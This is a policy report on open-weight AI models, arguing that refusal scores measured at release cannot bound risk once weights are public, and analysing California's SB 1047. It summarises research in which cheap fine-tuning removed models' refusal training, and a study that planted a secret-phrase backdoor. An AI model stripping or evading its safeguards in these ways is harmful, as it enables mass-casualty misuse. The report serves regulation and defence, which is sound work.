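# Open-weight AI models and the limits of outcome-based safeguard requirements

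## What a safeguard requirement measures, and what publishing the weights changes

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are examples. People often call such models open source, but their developers usually keep the training data and code private, so "open-weight" is more accurate. A hosted model stays on servers that its developer or a licensee runs, and users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface.

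Lawmakers have started to write requirements for safeguards, meaning any measures meant to stop a model from helping with serious harm, such as a biological attack. Some requirements set a level of performance that the safeguards must reach, while others list steps that the developer must take. A required level makes sense while the developer controls the model. Once the weights are public, other people can change the model that passed the test, and it is much less clear what the pass was worth. Open-weight models can also be capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the best of them were less than a year behind the best hosted models on prominent benchmarks.

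### Weights, refusal training and fine-tuning

A language model is a large network of simple computing units. Every connection between two units has a strength, which is a number, and that number is a weight. Together the weights determine how the model turns a prompt into an answer. ("Parameters" is a slightly wider word that takes in a few other learned numbers. Most writers use the two interchangeably.)

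Training sets the weights. The first stage, pre-training, runs billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjusts the weights a little whenever the output is wrong. It takes weeks or months, uses most of the computing power, and gives the model most of its knowledge. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to turn a pre-trained model into an assistant. Refusal training is one form of fine-tuning. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards refusals that human raters approve of, until the model declines such requests in general. This changes how the model responds to a question about making a toxin but does not remove the biological knowledge from its weights.

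A model that refuses harmful requests can look the same from outside as one that lacks the capability to help. For example, two models might each fail to help with 99 of 100 harmful test requests. One learned virology in pre-training and was later trained to decline questions about its dangerous parts. The other was never trained on the dangerous parts and lacks the knowledge to help. A tester who only types prompts and counts the harmful answers would give both models the same score.

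The difference appears when someone trains the models further. The same kind of fine-tuning that taught a model to refuse can also weaken or remove its refusals, even by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, cites research in which harmless, commonly used datasets weakened a model's safety training. Removing knowledge is much harder than adding a refusal. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modest further training has consistently reversed the effects of methods meant to make a model forget a subject.

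### What a host controls and a publisher gives up

A person who asks a hosted model for help with a poison meets several obstacles besides the model's refusal. A filter may block the prompt or the answer. The host can watch for a pattern of suspicious requests and close the account. If someone discovers a trick that gets past these safeguards, the host can patch the system for every user at once or withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model and restored an earlier version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

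None of these controls carries over to a downloaded copy. Filters are separate programs that run beside the model, and Casper and colleagues call them trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. The developer has no account to close and no traffic to watch, so it may never learn of misuse. Users are free to ignore patches, and the developer cannot recall copies. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, but a determined person can use a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere. Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o episode with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote and for which no similar reversal was possible.

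Only what is inside the weights survives the download, and the weights are exactly what the new owner can edit.

Users still find prompts that defeat hosted models' safeguards, and Tse and colleagues note that customers can also override them through the fine-tuning services some hosts sell. Thieves could also steal the weights, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Some arrangements fall between hosting and publication, such as giving access only to approved researchers. Publication differs from all of these because a developer can't undo it, whereas a developer that hosts a model can still publish the weights later.

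### Rules about results and rules about steps

An outcome-based requirement sets a level of performance that a safeguard must reach and lets the developer decide how to reach it. For example, in *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) consider it reasonable to hold an AI-assisted braking system to the same standard performance test as any other brake. The regulator checks whether the car stops but leaves the design to the manufacturer. A comparable rule for a language model would require it to decline at least 99% of the requests in a fixed set of harmful prompts.

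A process duty requires a developer to take specified steps, whatever the result. In many places, food safety law requires a producer to draw up a plan identifying the hazards in its own plant, put protective procedures in place and keep records. Coglianese and Lazer named this approach in *Management-Based Regulation* and contrasted it with rules that prescribe a technology or a level of performance. An AI developer under such a duty might have to test a model for dangerous capabilities and record the results and its reasons for releasing the model.

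Coglianese and Crum prefer process duties for AI mainly because general-purpose models have so many uses, and change so fast, that a regulator would struggle to say which outputs to measure. This objection to measuring outputs applies to hosted models as much as to models with published weights. Coglianese and Crum also cite evidence that process duties can work, including a fall in food-borne illness after planning rules came in, but they warn that good results are never guaranteed. Because process duties require steps rather than results, a company can carry out every required step and still release something dangerous.

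Publishing a model's weights also means that the model people use may not be the one that was tested. A brake test is useful because cars on the road nearly always have the brakes that passed it. An owner can ruin the brakes on one car but has to repeat the work on the next. Once a model's weights are public, one person can remove its refusals and post the modified version, and everyone else only has to download it.

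### Why a score at release does not limit the worst case

In this report's notation, which is not standard, R(M, A, B) is the greatest harm that anyone can cause with model M by any attack in class A that uses at most B resources. An attack is anything a person might do with the model or to it, from rewording a question to retraining the whole network. Resources include money, computing, data and skilled labour. Enlarging A or increasing B can never reduce R, because every attack that was available before is still available.

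The argument then goes as follows.

1. Testers send harmful prompts to the version the developer is about to release. Call the worst result they obtain S. For any budget B at least as large as theirs, S is no greater than R(M, prompts, B), and it may well be smaller, because somebody else may think of a better prompt.
2. If the model is hosted, attackers are mostly limited to what the interface allows, so the testers are trying roughly the kind of thing that attackers will try. S is an imperfect estimate of the relevant risk, but it is an estimate of the right thing. When a new attack turns up, the host can also remove it from A.
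3. If the weights are public, A contains every prompt and also every modification of the model. Therefore S ≤ R(M, prompts, B) ≤ R(M, prompts and modifications, B).
4. A regulator who wants to prevent serious harm needs a ceiling on the right-hand quantity. The test gives a floor. A rule that S must stay below some limit can therefore be satisfied while the right-hand quantity is as large as you like.

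The two imaginary virology models show how wide the gap between S and R can be. S is close to zero for both. After fine-tuning removes the refusals, at the same modest cost for each model, R is large for the one that learned virology and still small for the one that did not.

Tse and colleagues make the same point. They write that ordinary tests of inputs and outputs indicate only a lower bound on worst-case behaviour, and that developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning. They recommend that developers attack their own models before release. Such attacks give a higher and much more informative lower bound, but not the "tighter upper bounds" that Tse and colleagues describe, because somebody else may still find a modification that does more damage. Casper and colleagues point out that testing every kind of tampering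 would take a prohibitive amount of computing, and that safeguards which withstand some kinds have failed against others.

This is worse because developers can't recall published weights, so the relevant R covers the model's whole life. Over that time, computing gets cheaper and people invent new attacks. A technique discovered in 2028 will work on weights published in 2026.

Who pays B also matters. Tse and colleagues distinguish four tiers of actor, from ordinary users to groups with resources comparable to a developer's. They stress that the tiers interact, because a skilled team can remove the safeguards once and give the altered model away. The budget that counts is then that of the most capable person willing to share. But the largest models need expensive hardware and real expertise even to run, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to be concentrated among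 well-resourced actors. The strength of this protection depends on the size of the model, and it probably weakens as hardware improves.

### Targets that survive the argument

The argument disposes of refusal targets for open-weight models, at least as limits on what people can do with the model afterwards. (A refusal score still describes what an ordinary user will meet in the unmodified version, which is worth knowing.)

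It also rules out any target that sets no limit on the attacker's resources. If B is unlimited, an attacker can overwrite every weight in the file, so R no longer depends on which model the developer published, and no developer could meet the target. Casper and colleagues accept that, in practice, anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that the realistic aim is therefore to make harmful tampering sufficiently burdensome.

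That leaves two kinds of target. One is a requirement that the model lack a dangerous capability. Fine-tuning can remove a refusal and give access to a capability the model already had, but if the model never had it, the attacker has to find the missing knowledge and train the model on it. This protection is incomplete because a user can also paste a scientific paper into the prompt, and a model that never learned the subject may still be able to work from the text.

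The other is a requirement that undoing the safeguards take at least a certain amount of resources. In the notation, R(M, prompts and modifications, B) would have to stay below a limit for some stated B. This requirement is coherent, and there are proposals to standardise it. The argument above cannot settle the empirical questions of whether anyone can measure it reliably and whether any useful model would pass.

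Choosing B requires a view about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow. A release adds little for an attacker who can afford to train their own model, so a sensible B is below the cost of training one. Bengio and colleagues warn about relying on this comparison one release at a time, since a series of small increases can add up to a large one.

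### Counting the computing

Computing is the part of B that is easiest to put a number on. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind that chips perform in training. A good rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. The six comes from counting. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and working out how to correct the weights takes about twice as much again. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for those the formula needs the number in use.

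PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces an example from the European Commission's guidance, in which training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens of text takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The rule gives the same figure. *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, explains that developers can instead calculate compute from how long they ran their chips. Under the rule, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP, a threshold in EU law, at about 17 trillion tokens.

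The same formula gives a rough estimate of the computing needed for tampering. Fine-tuning and the original training involve the same number of parameters, so the ratio of their computing is the ratio of their tokens. Fine-tuning the Commission's example model on 3.3 million tokens, about as much text as a couple of dozen novels, would take a millionth of the computing used to train it. The attacker must also obtain suitable training data and know how to use it, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle the data would be.

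## Refusals removed from released models, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023, three research groups published measurements showing that very little fine-tuning is needed to undo the refusal training of Llama 2, an open-weight model family that Meta had released that year.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the smallest Llama 2 chat model and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI hosted and let customers fine-tune for a fee. They tested the models on 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibits, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Their main measure was the share of answers rated 5. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples raised this share to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. The change extended to requests outside the training examples, since the test requests did not overlap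 with them.

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned the largest Llama 2-Chat model, which has 70 billion parameters. They used one GPU (the kind of chip that runs most AI models) and spent under $200, including the cost of generating the training data. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions, and the fine-tuned model refused 5. Scores on two tests of general ability rose by a hundredth each, so neither test showed a decline.

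In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models from five organisations to remove their refusals, using 100 examples and an hour of GPU time. Meta had used about 100,000 examples to train its models for safety. The 200 test questions covered three subject areas absent from the 100 training examples. The training examples were all in English, yet an altered Llama 2 model also answered more than 90% of the harmful questions in Chinese and French.

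| Study | Model | Training examples | Harmful requests answered, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo (hosted) | 10 | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 10 | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 100 | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | not published | 5% | 99.4% |
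| Yang and colleagues | eight models, 7 or 13 billion parameters | 100 | 0% to 25.5% | 98.0% to 99.5% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. For example, Lermen and colleagues counted any response other than a refusal, while Qi and colleagues counted only answers with the top harmfulness rating.

Qi and colleagues also measured how harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training by accident. They fine-tuned both models on Alpaca, a popular collection of harmless instructions, and the share of answers given the highest harmfulness rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. They give the example of a company that adapts a model into a tutor for high school students and assumes that the original safety training still holds. A refusal score measured at release can therefore overstate how often later versions refuse, even when the people who made them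 meant no harm.

### Fine-tuning through a host

The cheapest of these attacks was on a hosted model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) uses that result to argue against restricting the release of weights. Most commercial providers sell fine-tuning, so on this view restricting release closes one route to a model without safeguards but doesn't fix the underlying weakness.

Gomes is right about the weakness, since GPT-3.5 Turbo came out worse than Llama 2 after training on ten examples. But the altered GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed on OpenAI's servers, where the customer could send it prompts but not download it. OpenAI could screen the training data, test the altered model or delete it.

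Qi and colleagues tested several such controls, with mixed results. A host could require safety examples in every customer's training data. Adding 100 of them to an attack that used 100 harmful examples cut the share of answers given the highest harmfulness rating from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original model's 1.8%. Screening the training data was less effective, since OpenAI's own filter flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. Testing the finished model can also fail. The researchers trained a model that gave answers with the highest harmfulness rating to 4.2% of ordinary test requests, but to 63.3% of the same requests when a secret phrase was added.

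So in 2023 a host's controls over fine-tuning were poor, and a hosted model's release score was not much of a guide to customers' versions either. A host can still tighten those controls, and Qi and colleagues gave OpenAI their results before publishing so that it could. A regulator could also require a host to limit how often every fine-tuned version complies with harmful requests. That would be hard to meet, but the host has all the versions on its own machines, while the publisher of an open-weight model doesn't know how many versions exist.

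The result for GPT-3.5 Turbo is a good reason to regulate fine-tuning services as well, but it only weakly supports treating the publication of weights as no worse than offering such a service. The experiments don't test Gomes's separate argument that restrictions push users towards unsupervised channels.

### Willingness and knowledge

A model that complies with a request for help with a weapon may still give useless answers. The 2023 experiments mostly measured whether models complied, and Lermen and colleagues themselves thought the models of the time had limited potential for misuse.

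Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combined willingness with knowledge. They tested five Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. For each model they estimated two quantities:

- *a*, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security that stand in for dangerous knowledge;
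- *c*, the share of openly dangerous requests that the model complies with.

They call the product *a* × *c* the model's effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is the product after someone removes the safeguards minus the product before. Removal hardly changed *a*, so the gap is roughly

*a* × (*c* after − *c* before).

On the biology questions, *a* rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, and altered ones complied with up to 95%. If both the smallest and largest models complied at 5% before alteration and 95% after, multiplying those rates by *a* gives an increase from 0.03 to 0.52 for the smallest and from 0.04 to 0.81 for the largest. Actual compliance rates varied from model to model, but the gap between original and altered versions grew with size in both families.

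Before refusals were removed, the models' scores stayed roughly flat as size increased, because better refusals offset the extra knowledge. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception and complied much more often than the other Llama models. A regulator who saw only the scores from before removal would think that a 1-billion-parameter model and a 405-billion-parameter model were about equally safe to publish.

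The product is a crude measure. The multiple-choice questions are harmless, and a model may do well on them but badly on the practical problems a weapon-maker would face. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure would then overstate the danger. Random guessing among four options also gives an *a* of 25%, so even a model with no relevant knowledge gets a positive score once it stops refusing. The developers of these two families had used only ordinary safety training, so the results don't cover models hardened against tampering.

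Some of the alterations made answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, though the loss was smaller in larger models. Another kind of alteration caused almost no loss.

Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed what Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published about their safety testing and found no sign that any of them had tested a model with its safeguards removed. Expert advice has since moved toward this kind of testing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must consider the harm the model could do after malicious fine-tuning.

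### Altered models in circulation

*Badllama 3* (2024) put the computing time needed to remove refusals at hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 and minutes in 2024. Since then, the range of people who can remove them has changed more than the computing time required.

The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* reports on a 2026 investigation by the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety company. The Financial Times used a freely available program to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 produced code for stealing credit card details. Google replied that such removal is a known problem for all open models and that it evaluates its models before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close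 to the company said that it assesses models before release and holds back any that it considers catastrophic.

The program's author told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. Both figures are his own claims, and the first looks high next to a count by the security company 10a Labs. Its *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found about 338 newly altered models a month on Hugging Face between November 2025 and early March 2026, a little over half of them made with this program. That comes to roughly 800 models made with the program over the period. The author's figure may include repackaged copies, or the number of new models may have risen steeply in the spring.

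Other counts vary even more, mainly because they cover different things. NPR reported in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News) that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one technique, up from about 600 in 2024. 10a Labs covered all techniques but separated originals from copies, and found 3,471 altered models and 8,164 repackaged versions of them, most of which were compressed to run on ordinary computers. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) started from 17,104 models, but these were candidates gathered largely through search terms. 10a Labs sorted its candidates with a language model and had nobody check the results, so its totals are approximate too. The growth is more credible than any single total. By 10a Labs' count, the monthly number of newly altered models almost quadrupled from an average of about 89 before November 2025.

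One of the three busiest repackaging accounts disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but 10a Labs reports that copies of the account's models are still circulating. However, distribution is concentrated. The three accounts produced 52% of the repackaged versions, and Sokhansanj found in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* that the top 5% of providers accounted for over 60% of downloads. Hosting sites could therefore limit casual access to some extent if they were required to.

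None of these figures measures harm. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use altered models, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The largest group, 37%, were general chatbots. Security researchers use unguarded models, and police may use them to simulate attacks. NPR's evidence of serious misuse is anecdotal. For example, a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an unguarded model to research explosives.

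### Models too large for a home computer

About 41% of the entries in 10a Labs' count have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop or a consumer graphics card. Results from Dombrowski and colleagues suggest that small models also gain the least dangerous capability from losing their refusals. The most capable open-weight models are far larger. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.4-terabyte download, according to Forkast. Holding that much in fast memory would take at least 18 of the 80-gigabyte chips that Yang and colleagues used, which is a real obstacle for an amateur.

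Size does much less to prevent the removal itself. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an April 2026 evaluation of Kimi K2.5, which it calls the strongest open-weight language model of the time. The evaluators used less than $500 of computing for their fine-tuning demonstration. Sokhansanj found no relation between a model's size and how well its safeguards could be removed. Once someone posts a modified copy, others can use it without doing the fine-tuning themselves.

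The remaining barrier is the cost of running the model, and users can rent the hardware. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that large hosting platforms are expected to offer Kimi K3. A reputable platform may add filters and refuse to run altered versions, which would restore some of the controls lost when the model was published. Others won't, and 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned an altered model and sells access to it online, so its customers need no hardware.

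Running a fixed set of weights also gets cheaper as hardware costs fall. Gomes cites a popular Stanford estimate that the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Much of that drop comes from newer, smaller models that match the old one, which does not make an existing 1.4-terabyte file cheaper to run. The hardware trend in the same source, a fall of about 30% a year, is a better guide for fixed weights and would halve the cost in about two years.

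## California's SB 1047: a duty that reached modified copies

Because outsiders can remove an open-weight model's refusals for a few hundred dollars, lawmakers have to decide whether the original developer should be responsible for what a modified copy does. California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024, which would have made the developer responsible, within limits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later, so no court interpreted it. It is still one of the few attempts to specify in legislation where the original developer's responsibility for a modified model ends.

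### The models and copies it covered

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), written by Senator Scott Wiener, a "covered model" was one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing at market prices. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), estimated that the most advanced models used roughly a tenth of that computing.

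The bill dealt only with "critical harms", which were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage; similar losses from criminal conduct by a model acting with little human oversight; and other harms of comparable severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, a rough legal version of marginal risk.

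Most of the duties extended to derivatives, which included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies altered without fine-tuning. A fine-tuned copy of a covered model was also a derivative, unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. In that case, the copy was a new covered model, and whoever fine-tuned it became its developer. People who spent less on fine-tuning had no duties under the bill. The European Commission later set a similar threshold for people who modify models.

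The final text appears to contain a drafting mistake. It defined a fine-tuned derivative as a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) repeated the cost clause in its summary without comment. Taken literally, the clause excludes every copy whose fine-tuning cost $10 million or less. At the price implied by the bill's main threshold, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, so only copies whose fine-tuning cost between $10 million and $30 million would have counted as fine-tuned derivatives.

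| What a stranger does to a covered model | Status of the copy, read literally | Status as the drafters probably intended |
|---|---|---|
| Alters the weights without fine-tuning | Derivative | Derivative |
| Fine-tunes it for $200 | Neither derivative nor covered model | Derivative |
| Fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25 operations for $20 million | Derivative | Derivative |
| Fine-tunes it with 4 × 10^25 operations for $40 million | New covered model, with the stranger as developer | The same |

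The June draft had no cost clause in this definition, and the bill required courts to interpret it liberally to serve its purposes. A court would probably have treated the $200 copy as a derivative, and the rest of this section assumes it would have.

On that reading, the original developer was responsible for anything others could do to the model below the fine-tuning threshold. In terms of R(M, A, B), the bill included modifications in A, the class of attacks, and set B, the attacker's budget, at $10 million or more. Lermen and colleagues had removed Llama 2's refusals for less than $200.

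The Assembly committee noticed that the bill made developers responsible for far more fine-tuning than it takes to begin changing a model's behaviour. OpenAI had said that 50 to 100 examples are enough to begin that change, which the committee put at about 200,000 tokens. It compared this with a leaked and possibly unreliable figure of 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4's training data, 65 million times as many. The bill covered fine-tuning that used up to almost a third of the original computing. The committee wrote of guaranteeing a model's safety across that range, "It is not clear that this is possible." It responded by letting a state body revise the computing thresholds from 2027.

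### One altered release

Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing to train a model using 2 × 10^26 operations, teaches it to refuse questions about weapons, and publishes the weights. A stranger removes the refusals for $300 and posts the altered copy. Someone else downloads it and uses it in an attack that kills many people.

Before training began, the company would have needed a written safety and security protocol. It would have had to include a procedure for testing whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and explain how the tests dealt with later modifications. The bill expressly defined modification to include removing safeguards. It therefore avoided relying on an evaluation of the published version alone, an error Toh and Jain (2026) warn against in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*.

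Before publishing, the company had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to implement safeguards that would stop the model and its derivatives from causing such harm. A separate clause prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable such harm.

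Once the stranger had posted the altered copy, the bill required the company to do little about it. Every developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but only of its own training runs and of models and derivatives it controlled. The duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours also covered derivatives only if the developer controlled them. Because a publisher can't recall its weights, nearly all of the bill's legal requirements applied to the decision to publish them.

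If California's Attorney General could show that the company had broken one of its duties and that the violation caused the deaths, the penalty for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute, or $15 million here. The penalty for later violations could reach 30%, and the company could also owe damages. The company could not have protected itself with a licence that shifted liability to whoever downloaded the model, because the bill made such terms void.

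### Whether "reasonable care" meant results or steps

In this example, people died even though the company might have done everything a careful developer could do. Whether it broke the law depends on the meaning of "reasonable care" in the bill.

Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains it as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the situation. Its author, Calvin, worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The bill named four considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. All four concern the developer's conduct,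 so a disaster would not by itself have proved a violation.

The bill called these considerations "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could follow its protocol exactly and still lose in court. Under a pure process duty, following the protocol would have been enough. The prohibition on release depended on the level of risk and did not mention care.

If the standard required only that the company follow a process, the company could have removed the model's refusals itself, found that the altered model gave real help with a biological weapon, recorded the finding and published anyway. The prohibition on release makes that reading very hard to defend. If the standard concerned only outcomes, the company had to keep the risk from every derivative below some level. Refusal training could not have achieved this, because anyone could undo it, so the company could lawfully have published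 only a model that was tolerably safe without its refusals.

On the most natural reading, the bill required developers to take a list of steps and also to keep risk below a ceiling, and hard cases would turn on the ceiling. Publishing a model that offers little beyond public information, even with its refusals removed, would have been lawful. Publishing one that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would not have been, however well the released version refused. For models in between, the bill did not put a number on "unreasonable" risk, so a developer's lawyers would have had to guess how a court would weigh a small chance of mass deaths against the benefits of publication. The bill's comparison with other developers adds to the uncertainty, because it was unclear whether a publisher's protocol should be compared with those of other publishers or with those of hosts, who can monitor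 their users.

An earlier draft explicitly counted a capability as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it. The June amendments deleted that sentence, but the final bill still required developers to explain how their tests dealt with modifications.

A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argued instead for strict liability, under which developers pay for the harm their systems cause even if they were careful. This would have avoided the dispute over what care requires. It would also have made publishing a model a financial risk for the developer without prohibiting it.

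### The objection that nobody can guarantee a modified model

Opponents focused on the modified copies. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* pointed out that Meta probably can't stop people from fine-tuning away Llama's refusals, so the only way to comply with an earlier version of the bill might be to keep the weights private. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, wrote in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that it was practically impossible for any developer to ensure that nobody used its model to cause harm on the scale the bill described. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) objected that the bill would hold the original developer liable for other people's misuse and would damage open-source development and academic research. She added, in a passage Marcus quotes in his reply, *Dear Fei-Fei*, that developers cannot predict every use of their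 models.

Nobody can predict every use of a model, but by 2024 it was predictable that people would remove its refusals, because several groups had published the cost of doing so. A reasonable developer would have planned for it. Developers' claim that they can't prevent such removal is much stronger than their claim of unpredictability, at least for safeguards that consist of refusal training.

The bill's supporters answered partly with amendments. In June the Assembly committee limited the shutdown duty for derivatives to those the developer controlled, after the California Chamber of Commerce complained that it would impede open release. Bengio (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, welcomed that exception as one designed to make compliance possible for open-source developers. The August amendments, as Calvin describes them, made several further changes:

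- "Reasonable assurance" that a model was safe became "reasonable care" throughout the bill.
- The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning became permanent, so no agency could impose duties on people who spent less.
- Civil penalties applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.
- A developer was responsible for harm done with a modified model only if its own model had caused or materially enabled that harm.

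In Calvin's example, a malicious actor turns a safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The original developer would not be liable, because access to its model made no difference.

These changes met the objection as Ng and others had stated it, because the final bill did not require a guarantee. They also protected nearly everyone who fine-tunes models. They did much less for a company that wanted to publish a model with dangerous knowledge and refusals that could be removed. Such a model materially enables an attacker, and the company would know that before release. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* had asked the legislature to limit developers' obligations to situations they control. The legislature did so for shutdown, but the prohibition on release still covered every derivative.

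Some supporters thought the law should work this way. Bengio argued that for models much more advanced than those of 2024, society had to act before an open release, because nobody can reverse one. He cited an open-source model that people were using to generate child sexual abuse material on a massive scale, in breach of its terms of use. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener supported open models and argued that the bill would encourage developers to reduce risks early without unduly burdening the people who build on their work. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), issued as the bill went to the governor, still warned of serious harm to the open-source ecosystem.

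The remaining disagreement was over whether some models are too dangerous to publish, and amending the standard of care could not settle it.

### The veto and the federal advice to wait

Newsom (2024) does not mention open weights, fine-tuning or derivatives in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, dated 29 September. He objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and thought a California-only law might be justified if it rested on evidence.

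The veto is therefore poor evidence that making developers answerable for modified copies is unworkable. Newsom preferred rules based on the setting in which people use a system, but such rules would raise their own difficulty for open-weight models, because the publisher doesn't know in which settings people will use them.

Two months earlier, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, had advised the federal government to monitor the risks of open weights but not to restrict the weights of models then available (NTIA 2024). It found the evidence on marginal risk insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended a cycle in which the government collects evidence, compares it with thresholds fixed in advance for each risk, and acts when a threshold is crossed. The possible actions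 ranged from measures other than restricting weights, such as controls on physical materials, to a ban on publishing certain classes of weights.

The agency shared Newsom's doubts about size as a measure. It noted that Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on several benchmarks.

SB 1047 would have made each developer responsible for investigating its own model and withholding it if the risk was unreasonable. In its report, the NTIA instead wanted the government to gather strong evidence about a class of models before restricting any of them, but it admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks.

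Waiting for evidence is also a problem when publication is irreversible, and the NTIA acknowledged that restrictions work best before a capability appears in any open-weight model. It proposed studying the best hosted models to preview what open-weight models will be able to do, and called the time before they catch up the "policymaking runway". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the gap at less than a year, which would leave little time to detect a danger, agree on a response and pass a law.

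### SB 53 and published frameworks

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which became law. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the bill's disclosure duties. Developers that use extremely large amounts of computing and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a transparency report for each model they release. Developers that meet only the computing threshold must provide a shorter, high-level report.

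The committee stressed that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures, in which developers have to explain "whether and how" they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. California chose a procedural duty, centred on publication, instead of SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care over derivatives. On the committee's account, a company about to release a model's weights could meet the disclosure requirement with a framework that barely covers what strangers might do to the model, though critics could at least read that framework.

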